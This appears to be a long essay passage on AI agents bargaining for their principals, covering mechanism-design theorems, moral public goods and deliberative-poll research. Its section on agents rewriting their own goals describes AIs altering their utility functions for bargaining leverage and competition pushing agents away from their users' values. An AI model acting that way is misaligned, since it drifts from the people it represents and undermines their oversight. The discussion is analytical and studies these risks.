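Ben, who is poor, got €33 because his agent accurately represented how much he needed the money. If he instead gives his agent the goal of valuing every euro equally, it will get him €50. Ben prefers €50 by his own values, so an agent that doesn't share those values serves him better. The agent doesn't have to lie, because it can truthfully report its own goals.

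This distortion sometimes seems harmless, and perhaps even fair. Kıbrıs describes a result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian for people who can misrepresent only their attitude to risk. Under Nash's rule, everyone does best by appearing as willing to take risks as possible, and when there is a single good to divide, they split it equally. Later work allowed people to misreport which goods they prefer. For a large class of two-person bargaining rules, the outcomes then include those of a market in which both people start with equal shares and trade.

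Other distortions do far more damage. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary agent, but two such agents will get nothing, because they can't both have $80.

| | Other agent is ordinary | Other agent demands $80 |
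|---|---|---|
| Your agent is ordinary | You get $50 | You get $20 |
| Your agent demands $80 | You get $80 | You get nothing |

Suppose many people choose agents without knowing whom they will meet. Demanding agents earn more than ordinary ones when nearly everyone has an ordinary agent, but less when nearly everyone has a demanding one. The two kinds do equally well when 60% are demanding. At that point, 36% of negotiations fail and people get $32 on average, although they could all have had $50. The negotiations fail because of the goals people gave their agents, even though the agents know each other's goals perfectly.

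A rule against distorted goals would help, but enforcing it would mean comparing each agent's goals with its principal's real values. That is especially hard if the agent is supposed to represent reflective values, which the principal may not know either.

Distorting an agent's values can also protect the person it represents. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips, and its enemies make lots of green paperclips to hurt it, which is what it originally wanted. Ben's agent could similarly come to hate something that doesn't bother Ben, so that anyone threatening the agent would threaten it with that.

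### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An advanced agent might make such changes without its principal's help. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI could have reason to rewrite its own goals if other agents are powerful enough for their behaviour to matter to it, those agents can at least partly observe its goals, and it expects the change to serve its current goals better. For instance, an AI that came to hate breaking promises would find partners more easily, and one that came to value revenge would be a less attractive target for attack.

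They then consider an extremely competitive world in which many AIs with the same technology fight over scarce resources, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind their rivals. Each AI puts a fraction p of its concern into goals that influence other agents and the rest into what it originally wanted. An AI with a slightly higher p gets slightly more resources, so the others have to match it or die, and p rises toward 1. If one set of goals is best for this purpose, all the survivors will end up with nearly the same values.

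That would be agreement among the agents rather than their principals, and it would involve no reflection. The values would spread because agents that held them won negotiations. An observer who saw so many agreeable, like-minded agents might think they had discovered what everybody really wanted, when their shared values were only the ones that had survived.

Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence might not happen. Different goals might work best in different places, or a mixture of goals might be stable, as when aggressive agents do well only while there are enough passive ones to exploit. An AI might also refuse to let its original goal disappear completely.

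Personal agents would probably face milder competition, because their principals own the resources and can replace an agent that stops caring about them. But people might replace a faithful agent with one that got better deals. The competition that Krier relies on could then reward providers for agents whose goals were slightly better for bargaining but slightly further from what their users value, particularly if users could see the deals more easily than the goals.

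Agents might also become alike by forming alliances. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, each could prove its good faith by adopting half of the other's goal. If all agents did this, each would have some concern for every principal, much like an ideal group. The amount of concern would still depend on what each side could demand.

Miller and colleagues also describe how such an alliance could go wrong. The two AIs, which now value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, meet a third that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. The third AI threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that the three together could make enough extra thumbtacks to compensate for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI accepted each change because it looked like an improvement at the time, but it now wants to destroy paperclips, the only thing it was built to make.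 It could have avoided this by refusing any future change that didn't serve its original goals, but that would have given the thumbtack maker less reason to trust it.

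## Economic theory of deals among very many parties

The bargaining models so far mostly involve two people who know each other's preferences. If everyone had a loyal agent, millions of people could have a stake in the same deal, and each agent would know things about its principal that the others couldn't see. Either change makes bargaining harder, and together they can make some worthwhile deals almost impossible.

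### The Coase theorem

Paul's drumming is worth €30 a week to him and costs his neighbour Rosa €50 a week in lost sleep. If the law lets Rosa forbid it, Paul can't offer enough to change her mind, and the drumming stops. If the law lets Paul drum, Rosa can pay him between €30 and €50 a week to stop, so the drumming still stops. According to the Coase theorem, on which Krier's essay builds, people will always bargain their way to an efficient outcome like this one if their rights are clear, their contracts are enforceable and bargaining costs nothing. In a stronger version, the outcome is also the same whoever holds the right at the start, although the starting right affects who ends up with more money.

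Coase didn't examine the negotiation itself in much depth, as Medema (2016) points out in a survey of the theorem's history. He wanted to show that, in theory, taxes and regulation weren't necessary to deal with harms like Rosa's, and he was eager to move on to the real world, where bargaining costs something.

What counts as efficient also depends on what people can pay. If Rosa is poor and can't spare more than €20, Paul will go on drumming in the second case, and that outcome is also efficient in the theorem's sense.

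AI agents could make the assumption of costless bargaining much more realistic. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) predicts that they will lower the cost of finding partners, comparing prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Agents could also make it easier to verify identities and find out what people want. An agent's time costs so little that it could start negotiating a summer rental with many landlords at once, a year and a half ahead.

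Agents would also create some new problems. Applications that take little effort to send can flood employers and make it harder for them to find the right person, and firms may make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to withhold information when that gets their users a better price. They mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, so that sellers couldn't take advantage of knowing who the buyer was. A loyal agent would have good reason to keep such secrets, however easy bargaining became.

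### When only you know what something is worth to you

Ann is selling a bicycle that Ben might buy. Each knows what the bicycle is worth to them, but the other knows only that this value is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100. They should trade whenever the bicycle is worth more to Ben than to Ann.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) proves that no procedure can guarantee that a buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer values the item more, if both are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money. The theorem assumes that their values are independent, the ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within a range could occur. It covers every possible bargaining game because a mediator could reproduce the result of any game by asking both people for their values and then playing the game for them. Neither would gain by lying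 to the mediator, who would already be using the strategy that was best for them given their true value.

The following procedure does reward honesty, but it needs outside money. Ann and Ben each report a value. If Ben's is higher, he gets the bicycle and pays the amount Ann reported, while Ann receives the amount Ben reported. Neither can get a better price by lying. But if Ann says €40 and Ben says €70, Ben pays €40 and Ann receives €70, so someone else has to supply the remaining €30. Averaged over all possible values, including those for which they don't trade, the shortfall is €16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every efficient voluntary procedure needs an average subsidy at least this large.

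Without a subsidy, the best Ann and Ben can do is trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least €25. They can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if Ben's price is at least as high as Ann's. When each plays well against the other, Ann asks for two-thirds of her value plus €25, and Ben offers two-thirds of his value plus €8.33. Suppose the bicycle is worth €40 to Ann and €60 to Ben. She asks for €51.67 and he offers €48.33, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at €50.

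The average gain in this game is €14.06 out of a possible €16.67, or about 84%. The two parties miss 44% of the trades worth making, but those are the ones in which they had least to gain.

Even cleverer agents can't exceed 84% here if each still exaggerates whenever that helps its principal. Two people who were too honest to exaggerate would do better than two perfectly strategic agents.

The loss is not always a serious problem. If everyone knows that the bicycle is worth less than €50 to Ann and more than €50 to Ben, they can trade at €50 without revealing their exact values. In a market with many buyers and sellers of the same kind of bicycle, the losses shrink as the market grows, because each individual has little influence on the price.

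The stronger version of the Coase theorem can also fail when the parties have private information. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that, under fairly specific assumptions, even the most efficient bargaining procedure favours the status quo. If Rosa and Paul can't see how much the drumming matters to each other, whoever has the law on their side is more likely to get their way. The starting rights would then affect what happens as well as who pays.

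### A park that nobody will pay for

Large markets work better when each person has little influence, but that same lack of influence can be disastrous when people want to pay for something they will all share.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a group that can approve a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member's gain or loss is known only to that member and is independent of everyone else's. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability that the group approves an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

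Suppose a town is considering a park that would cost €40 per resident. Each resident is equally likely to value the park at €100 or at nothing, so it is worth building if at least 40% of residents value it. Those who don't value it won't pay, so the others have to cover the whole cost. But anyone who values the park can pretend not to.

Suppose a park is worth €100 to Asha. She will admit this only if her bill is no more than €100 times the increase in the chance of getting the park that results from her honesty. In a big town, one person's answer hardly changes that chance, so she will pay hardly anything.

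We can work out how much this costs the town. In this example, each resident who loves the park can bring in at most €100. Each one who doesn't care effectively costs the scheme €100, because building a park for people who pay nothing makes it more tempting for the rest to pretend. If a share h of the residents love the park, the scheme can therefore collect on average no more than

100 × (2h − 1)

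euros per resident in the cases where the town builds it. This covers the €40 only if h averages at least 70% in those cases.

With ten residents, the park is worth building 83% of the time, but the best voluntary scheme gets it built only 24% of the time. With a hundred residents, it is worth building 98% of the time, but the best voluntary scheme gets it built in about one in 15,000 cases.

*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar collapse for schemes meant to perform well when the designer has no reliable probabilities for what people want. Even if a large enough share of people value the good highly that it is clearly worth having, the chance that the group gets it falls toward zero as the group grows.

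These results depend on everybody's right to refuse. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) describes free-riding as "at bottom, a participation problem". If the town could compel people to take part, it could use an efficient scheme without an outside subsidy, although some residents would expect to lose by it. With suitable property rights at the start, a little compulsion may be enough. Mailath and Postlewaite's result is also less relevant when people's values are closely related, because each person's answer can then be used to check the others. Values may be related in this way when a pollutant harms everyone similarly.

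But a loyal agent is supposed to refuse any deal that leaves its principal worse off. If every agent does this and none can see the others' preferences, their situation is a lot like the town's.

### Could agents prove what their principals want?

Agents might avoid the limits these theorems set by making preferences less private. Ben's agent could let a neutral program inspect its records and certify that the bicycle is worth €60 to him. If Ann's agent did the same, the program could set a price of €50.

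Ben might prefer to keep quiet, but buyers with low values would gladly prove them to get a low price, so Ann's agent would assume that anyone who stayed silent had a high value. Moderately keen buyers would then gain by proving that they were no keener than that, and so on until nearly everyone had disclosed. For deals between two people, this seems a realistic way around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, though it would reduce privacy somewhat.

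Making each contract depend on what everyone says helps less when there are millions of people. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied one party making contracts with many others whose decisions affect each other. If each contract can depend on everyone's answer, that party can reach an efficient outcome by threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment. But this fails if there is a little noise that shrinks more slowly than the number of people grows. If one agent in 10,000 refuses by accident, a deal among a million people has to survive about 100 refusals. Each agent then knows that one deliberate refusal would make almost no difference.

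Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a stranger problem, which arises if people can change their own values. Suppose you expect somebody to design a scheme that bills everyone who cares about a certain cause. You could arrange to stop caring about it. Your agent could then truthfully prove that you had no interest in the cause, and other people would pay for what you used to want. Everyone else who cares has the same incentive, so they might all stop caring and the cause would get nothing. The designer could promise in advance to bill anyone who had ever cared, but that would require a reliable history of everybody's values. It could also start a race to commit first between the designer and the people trying to avoid the bill.

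In the last section, people gave their agents distorted goals to get better deals. Here, the prospect of bargaining would change people's own values, for reasons unrelated to reflection.

Reflective values would also be hard to certify. If Carlsmith is right that different methods of reflection can lead the same person to different values, two honest agents could certify different values for one principal. The principal could then look for the method that produced the smallest bill.

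### Moral public goods

People may want a good for moral reasons even if they will never use it, such as poverty relief in a distant country or an end to factory farming. Forethought calls such a good a moral public good, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The economist Milton Friedman described the basic problem in 1962. The sight of poverty distressed him, but he benefited from its relief just as much if someone else paid for it.

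Suppose a million people each own one unit of some resource. Each values using it privately at 1, and values each unit that anyone gives to a shared cause at 0.00001. Your total then depends on what you and the others do:

| | You keep your unit | You give your unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Everybody else gives | about 11 | 10 |

Nobody gives alone, because they would be trading something worth 1 to them for something worth 0.00001. If all 1,000,000 people give, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, ten times what they would have if nobody gave. But each person is still better off keeping their own unit, whatever the others do.

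This is one of the best reasons to think that a deal could match the ideal even if people's reflective values mostly differ. These people care 100,000 times more about their private projects than about an equal contribution to the shared cause, yet they would all prefer a world devoted entirely to the cause. A small overlap in values could therefore have a huge effect on the outcome. Mixed planets can't have as large an effect, since even a planet nearly perfect for both sides would at most double what each got from an even split.

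Forethought concludes that how selfish people are may matter less than what they happen to agree on. They might agree on something terrible, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly, or on something with little value.

The deal still needs a way to stop people from keeping their unit while others give. One idea is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Each person then has a reason to sign, but a single stubborn or confused person can block the deal for the other 999,999. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile, but people are again tempted to let others give in their place.

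Forethought modelled the 90% version. With 1,000 people who each value a unit spent on the cause 1% as much as a unit for private use, the contract would give each person nine units' worth of benefit for the one they give up, and it succeeds about a third of the time. Our million people would also get nine for one, but their contract practically never succeeds. Your signature makes a difference only if the contract is exactly one signature short without it. The chance of this can reach about 1 in 24 with 1,000 people, but with a million it is never more than about 1 in 750, which is too low to make giving up a unit worthwhile.

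Even much larger gains may not persuade enough people to sign. In one of Forethought's cases, 100 million people could each get $900 worth of benefit for $1, yet enough of them almost never sign. Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails hardly helps, because people are tempted to stay out of a contract that succeeds. Matching people's donations could attract more of them, but someone has to provide the matching money.

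Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people for causes they vote for. In the example, the million people can't make the deal by contract, but all of them should vote for a compulsory scheme, since each would rather have 10 than 1. In a real population, though, the tax would also fall on people who don't share the cause.

If the agents were copies of one AI model, they might solve the problem another way. An agent could reason that the others think as it does and will probably make the same choice. Its options would then seem to be 10 if it gives and 1 if it keeps. Forethought considers this kind of reasoning for correlated agents in distant parts of the universe who can't contact each other. This reasoning is less dependable for personal agents, because users could switch to a provider whose agents kept their unit while the copies gave theirs away.

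All of this also assumes that people give more when their giving does more good. Forethought notes that people today seem to spend a roughly fixed share of their money on moral causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is extremely effective. If people kept this habit after reflection, coordination would produce more good from the same donations but wouldn't lead people to donate more.

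### Coalitions

People don't have to cooperate with everyone. In another example, a nationalist values a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on a worldwide cause at 0.0001. A billion of the world's ten billion people share this national loyalty. If everyone in a deal spends one unit, a deal among the nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to each of them, while a worldwide deal is worth only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. The nationalist's loyal agent should join the smaller group, so the most widely shared values may not get the resources.

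Coalitions can also fail to settle. Suppose Ines, Paul and Mei have €90 to divide, and any two of them can decide the split. They start with €30 each. Ines and Paul see that they could take €45 each and leave Mei with nothing. Mei then offers Paul €60 if he joins her instead, keeping €30 for herself. Now Ines has nothing, so she offers Mei €45 to leave Paul, and so on.

This can happen to any division. For no pair to gain by breaking away, every pair would already need at least €90 between them. There are three pairs, so their totals would have to add up to at least €270. Each person belongs to two pairs, so that sum counts everyone's money twice, and the three people would need at least €135 together. They have only €90. Votes on dividing money under this rule can therefore always go in circles, whereas the vote on the spare room did so because of an unlucky set of rankings.

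With many parties, the Coase theorem's prediction of an efficient outcome is less secure, even if bargaining is free and nobody has secrets. Free bargaining may make alliances less stable, since the effort of arranging a new one helps hold an old one together. Binding contracts would stop the cycle of alliances breaking up and being replaced by locking in some coalition, perhaps the first to form. With AI agents, that could be two people whose agents reached each other a few milliseconds before the others did.

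Requiring everyone's consent would also stop the cycle, but it would give each person a veto, and the town would again have no park. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* mentions a result by Felix Bierbrauer and Martin Hellwig that suggests it is hard to find a rule in between. They showed that if a scheme for public goods has to resist manipulation by coalitions under a wide range of circumstances, it must be a form of voting. Voting, like the median rule for the heating, ignores how much people care.

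### Those without an agent

Chickens have no agents to bargain for them. If a farm and its customers agreed on smaller cages and both gained, the deal would count as efficient because the chickens aren't parties to it.

People who care about chickens could object. Suppose the smaller cages are worth €10 million to the farm and its customers, and a million people would each pay €20 to prevent them. Those people together could outbid the farm with €20 million. But the chickens' welfare is a moral public good for them, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. In bargaining, animals' interests count only as much as people care about them, and may count for less because of this free-riding.

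We could appoint an agent for the chickens, but it would have nothing to offer or withhold. To bargain, it would need enforceable rights, such as a veto over the size of cages. Somebody would have to grant those rights before the bargaining began, and that decision would mainly determine how much the chickens got.

Future people raise another difficulty, because today's deals affect who will exist. An agent for future people would have to decide whether it represented only those who would be born whatever the deal, or also those who would be born only under some deals.

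Digital minds, if they can have interests at all, would be hard to count. Shahidi and colleagues worry about people creating many fake identities to gain influence online, but copies of a digital mind might not be fake. If every copy had an equal say, whoever could afford the most copies could win any vote. If all the copies shared one say, a million minds could count for as little as one person.

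Loyal agents could still protect all these groups to some extent if their principals' reflective values included concern for them. Forethought warns that people may especially value minds like their own. A deal among humans might then fill the future with happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources.

### What competition rewards

Competition among agents could spread traits that nobody chose. Miller and colleagues imagine a world where rivalry wears away each AI's original goals. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* gives a bleak version in which the only AIs left value nothing but survival and growth.

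Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that competition usually produces variety rather than a single winner. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet many species coexist, because when one becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. Human values also came out of competition. People who cooperate can beat people who don't, so affection helped our ancestors survive and anger helped them punish cheats. Millidge thinks societies of AIs might arrive at something similar.

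Bargaining would converge on shared values only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need to gain by cooperating, communicate well, and remember who has cheated. Cheating has to be possible but punishable, since many human values exist to keep it in check. The agents also can't be too good at calculating, because people follow rules like "don't steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether they would get away with it.

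AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they could have longer memories and communicate much faster. But they might also read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible, or merge instead of trading. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have less to trade than a person with many interests. And an AI with enough computing power could keep calculating the best moment to betray its partners, which might never come. Millidge thinks such AIs could still have a civilization, but not values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

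In the discussion of the talk, one critic distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from acting friendly because it is useful. People drop the second kind of behavior as soon as it stops being useful, and so would an AI. Another critic pointed out that humans cooperate with humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. One respondent granted that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

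People whose agents depend on them for resources would have more protection than people in Millidge's scenario, though the rich would have more than the poor. The values Millidge describes also mostly concern partners who can reward or punish you, whereas a person's reflective values might well include concern for chickens, which can do neither.

### Many biased advisers and one user

In one setting, competition serves a user's values very well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who consults several AIs, none of which has exactly the user's goals.

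A doctor is choosing between two drugs with the help of two AIs, each sponsored by one of the manufacturers. Each AI aims both to help the patient get well and to sell its sponsor's drug. One company's sale is the other's loss, so the average of the two AIs' goals is just the patient's health. Suppose the doctor is about to make a worse choice than she would with full information, which either AI could give her. If she had that information, the patient would be better off, and whatever one sponsor lost the other would gain, so at least one of the AIs would benefit from telling her. The doctor therefore stays misinformed only if an AI fails to share information when doing so would serve its own goals.

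The general theorem requires some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions, plus a constant, to stay within ε of the user's. In any equilibrium, where no AI can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the user's utility is then at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned AI. She doesn't have to know the weights, but the AIs must commit to how they will behave, and she must understand those commitments and respond in the best way. A perfectly aligned AI must also be able to show her which action is best. Collina and colleagues prove that this last condition is unnecessary if she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

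They also checked whether a suitable average is likely to exist. One AI model, standing in for the user, judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model then played 100 imperfect AIs by working from 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single AI. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was 71–75%. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single AI.

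At first sight, this supports the hope for loyal agents. If the ideal is a weighted sum of everyone's reflective values, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, and each agent faithfully represents one person's reflective values, then the ideal is a weighted average of the agents' goals. The error ε would be zero, however selfish the principals were.

But in the theorem, the AIs only advise the person who makes the decision. The doctor already wants what is best for the patient, and the competing AIs help her find it. Loyal agents would play the same role only if they argued their principals' cases before a judge who already wanted the right weighted sum of everyone's values. When they bargain with each other instead, there is no such judge, and the weights depend on what each side can offer, threaten or refuse.

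## Experiments in which people deliberate

The doctor in the last example heard two biased advisers and then made up her own mind. Political scientists have put members of the public in a similar position, usually with more advisers and a whole weekend to think. CEV depends on what people would want if they had grown up farther together, which nobody can test. But experiments in which strangers discuss politics for a few hours or days can at least show whether reasoning together starts to move people toward shared views.

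### How a deliberative poll works

Ordinary opinion polls often ask people about things they have barely considered. A deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what they would think if they had considered them:

1. The organizers survey a random sample of the public.
2. They invite the same people to a weekend meeting and send them a briefing with arguments for and against each option.
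3. At the meeting, participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Moderators try to give everyone a turn without steering the discussion.
4. Before going home, participants privately answer the original questions again.

The groups don't have to reach a consensus, so participants have little reason to pretend they agree. Some polls survey a control group of people who stay at home, to see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

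The discussion seems to matter more than the briefing. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier polls that tested the two separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. An agent meant to help its principal reflect would probably have to do more than send a good summary.

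### Agreeing about what the choice is

Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along one line, the same for everyone, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. When preferences have this pattern, majority votes don't cycle (with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A), and a loyal agent has no reason to lie. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this pattern, using 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas, and the others covered the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, and an airport and tax sharing in New Haven, Connecticut.

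The rankings in a large group almost never all fit one line, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. Suppose 100 people rank coal, gas and wind power. If 80 of the rankings fit the line coal–gas–wind, and no other line fits more, the score is 0.8. Some line always fits a good number of rankings, so the score can't fall to zero. If nobody is indifferent between options, the minimum is two-thirds with three options and one-third with four.

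| Issues | Number | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention beforehand | 7 | +0.14 |
| Moderate attention | 3 | +0.12 |
| High attention | 3 | −0.01 |
| All | 13 | +0.10 |

The score rose most, from 0.52 to 0.80, on whether the towns around New Haven should share their tax revenue. The options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so it was easy to see how to place them on a line. Among the three prominent issues, the score rose by only 0.04 on the New Haven airport, barely changed on the monarchy and fell by 0.05 on Australia's head of state.

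Years of public argument hadn't brought people much closer to a single line on the prominent issues. These issues started with a higher average score than the obscure ones, 0.75, but they had only three options each, so the minimum was 0.67. Rescaled so that the minimum is 0 and a perfect fit is 1, the prominent issues started at about 0.25 and the obscure ones at about 0.23. This weakens the explanation from List and colleagues, who had expected smaller gains on prominent issues because people would already have talked about them a lot. The weekend didn't bring people much closer on these issues either. Participants who ended it knowing the most improved by 0.08, but the less knowledgeable ones got worse by 0.11.

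Agreeing more on how to arrange the options along a line did not generally lead participants to agree more on which option was best. List and colleagues also calculated what amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite option. It fell by about five percentage points on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, among those who gave a first choice, the share favouring new wind or solar plants fell from 68% to 16%, while the share favouring energy conservation rose from 11% to 47%. The chance that two people shared a favourite fell from 49% to 34%, even though the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose from 39% to 52%.

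This would help loyal agents agree on a deal, particularly if they used the median rule. It is not agreement in values.

The polls also suggest that it matters a great deal whether the agents bargain before or after their principals deliberate. On eight of the 13 issues, the option that would beat every other in a two-way vote changed over the weekend. In Australia, 52% of participants at first wanted a republic with a directly elected president. By the end, 64% preferred a president appointed by parliament, which was the proposal in the 1999 referendum. The wider public, which had not deliberated, voted the proposal down. An agent that represents what its principal wants today could therefore be badly wrong about what she would want after a few days' thought.

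### America in One Room

America in One Room, the best-known recent deliberative poll, covered issues on which people already had strong views. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas, and all but three completed the weekend. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

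Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. For each of these, most Republicans who took a position were on one side and most Democrats on the other, and at least 15% of each party had given the most extreme rating possible. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20, if we include a trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting.

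The gap between the parties, averaged from the published figures for all 26 proposals, fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. This is a large effect for one weekend, but more than three-quarters of the disagreement remained. On the Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were initially less polarized.

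Fishkin and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans came to feel more warmly toward each other. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

The parties often got closer without meeting in the middle:

| Proposal | Democrats before | Republicans before | Halfway between | Democrats after | Republicans after |
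|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| A government savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.6 |

Suppose each party had sent an agent to bargain over the savings bond before the weekend, and the agents had settled on the midpoint, 4.8. By Sunday, the average member of each party supported the bond less than that. On the refugee and trade proposals, the old midpoint also ended up above or below both parties' new averages. This happened on six of the 26 proposals. On most, including the minimum wage, the midpoint still lay between the two parties.

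Splitting the difference between average ratings is a crude model of bargaining, but the figures show that even a fair compromise between people's current views can miss what both sides would want after thinking about it. To avoid this, an agent would have to predict how its principal's views would change, or help its principal think the issue through, before negotiating.

### Ten months later

Most of the changes didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 before the weekend to 3.87 just after it, then rose to 4.05 by July 2020. On immigration, where views had changed most, it fell from 4.34 to 3.17, then rose to 4.01. When participants are compared with the control group,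 the long-term effect on policy views appears to vanish. Their warmer feelings toward the other party had faded too.

Participants did remain more interested in politics than the control group. They were more likely to follow the 2020 election campaign closely and to think their own opinions were worth listening to. Shortly before the election, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Some of that difference probably existed from the start, since the control group was slightly more Republican and more conservative. But after adjusting for people's earlier views and backgrounds, Fishkin and colleagues still found more support for Biden than expected among participants near the middle of the policy scale.

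Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversal undermines deliberative polls as a way of consulting the public. The polls are meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and people naturally forget some of those arguments afterward and return to their usual friends and news sources.

Changes of opinion that fade after deliberation are a problem for a loyal agent. Suppose a Republican arrives in Dallas wanting fewer refugees, leaves on Sunday wanting more, and wants fewer again by July. She formed her Sunday view after hearing the best arguments on both sides, but also after spending three days with unusually polite strangers. Her July view may reflect months of partisan advertising, or she may have decided that she got carried away that weekend. An agent could remind her of the arguments she found convincing in Dallas. If she heard them again and still wanted fewer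 refugees, bargaining for her Sunday view would be hard to justify.

### Talking with people who agree with you

Deliberation among like-minded people can have the opposite effect. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Views also became more alike within each group, and the division between the cities widened.

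The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this group polarization and gives two main reasons for it. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments people hear will be liberal ones, including some they hadn't thought of. People also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in. Deliberative polls work against both effects by using balanced briefings, mixed groups and private questionnaires. Sunstein (2000) accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, and attributes this to their setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue.

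The Colorado study was small, but together with the deliberative polls it is strong evidence that the results of reflection depend on whom people reflect with. People in Boulder and Dallas discussed politics with fellow citizens, and the main differences were who else was in the room and what the organizers gave them to read. "Growing up farther together" could mean reflecting in either kind of group. If people reflected mostly with their friends, their reflective values might end up further apart than their present ones.

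Personal agents could make this better or worse. An agent could introduce its principal to thoughtful people she would never otherwise meet. But if it learned its opinions from her and discussed politics only with her, their conversations could make her views more extreme, as discussion did in the like-minded Boulder groups.

### The Habermas Machine

Most of the research on AI as a mediator in these discussions builds on one system from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They typically worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower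 the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
3. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the best drafts to the group.
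4. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members rank those too.

The second step gives each person a very simple agent, a model that votes on their behalf. It works only from the paragraph or two that the person wrote, and it predicts what they would endorse now, not after long reflection. But unlike most hypothetical agents, it has to submit its result to the people it represents almost immediately.

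To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarizing everyone's opinions fairly.

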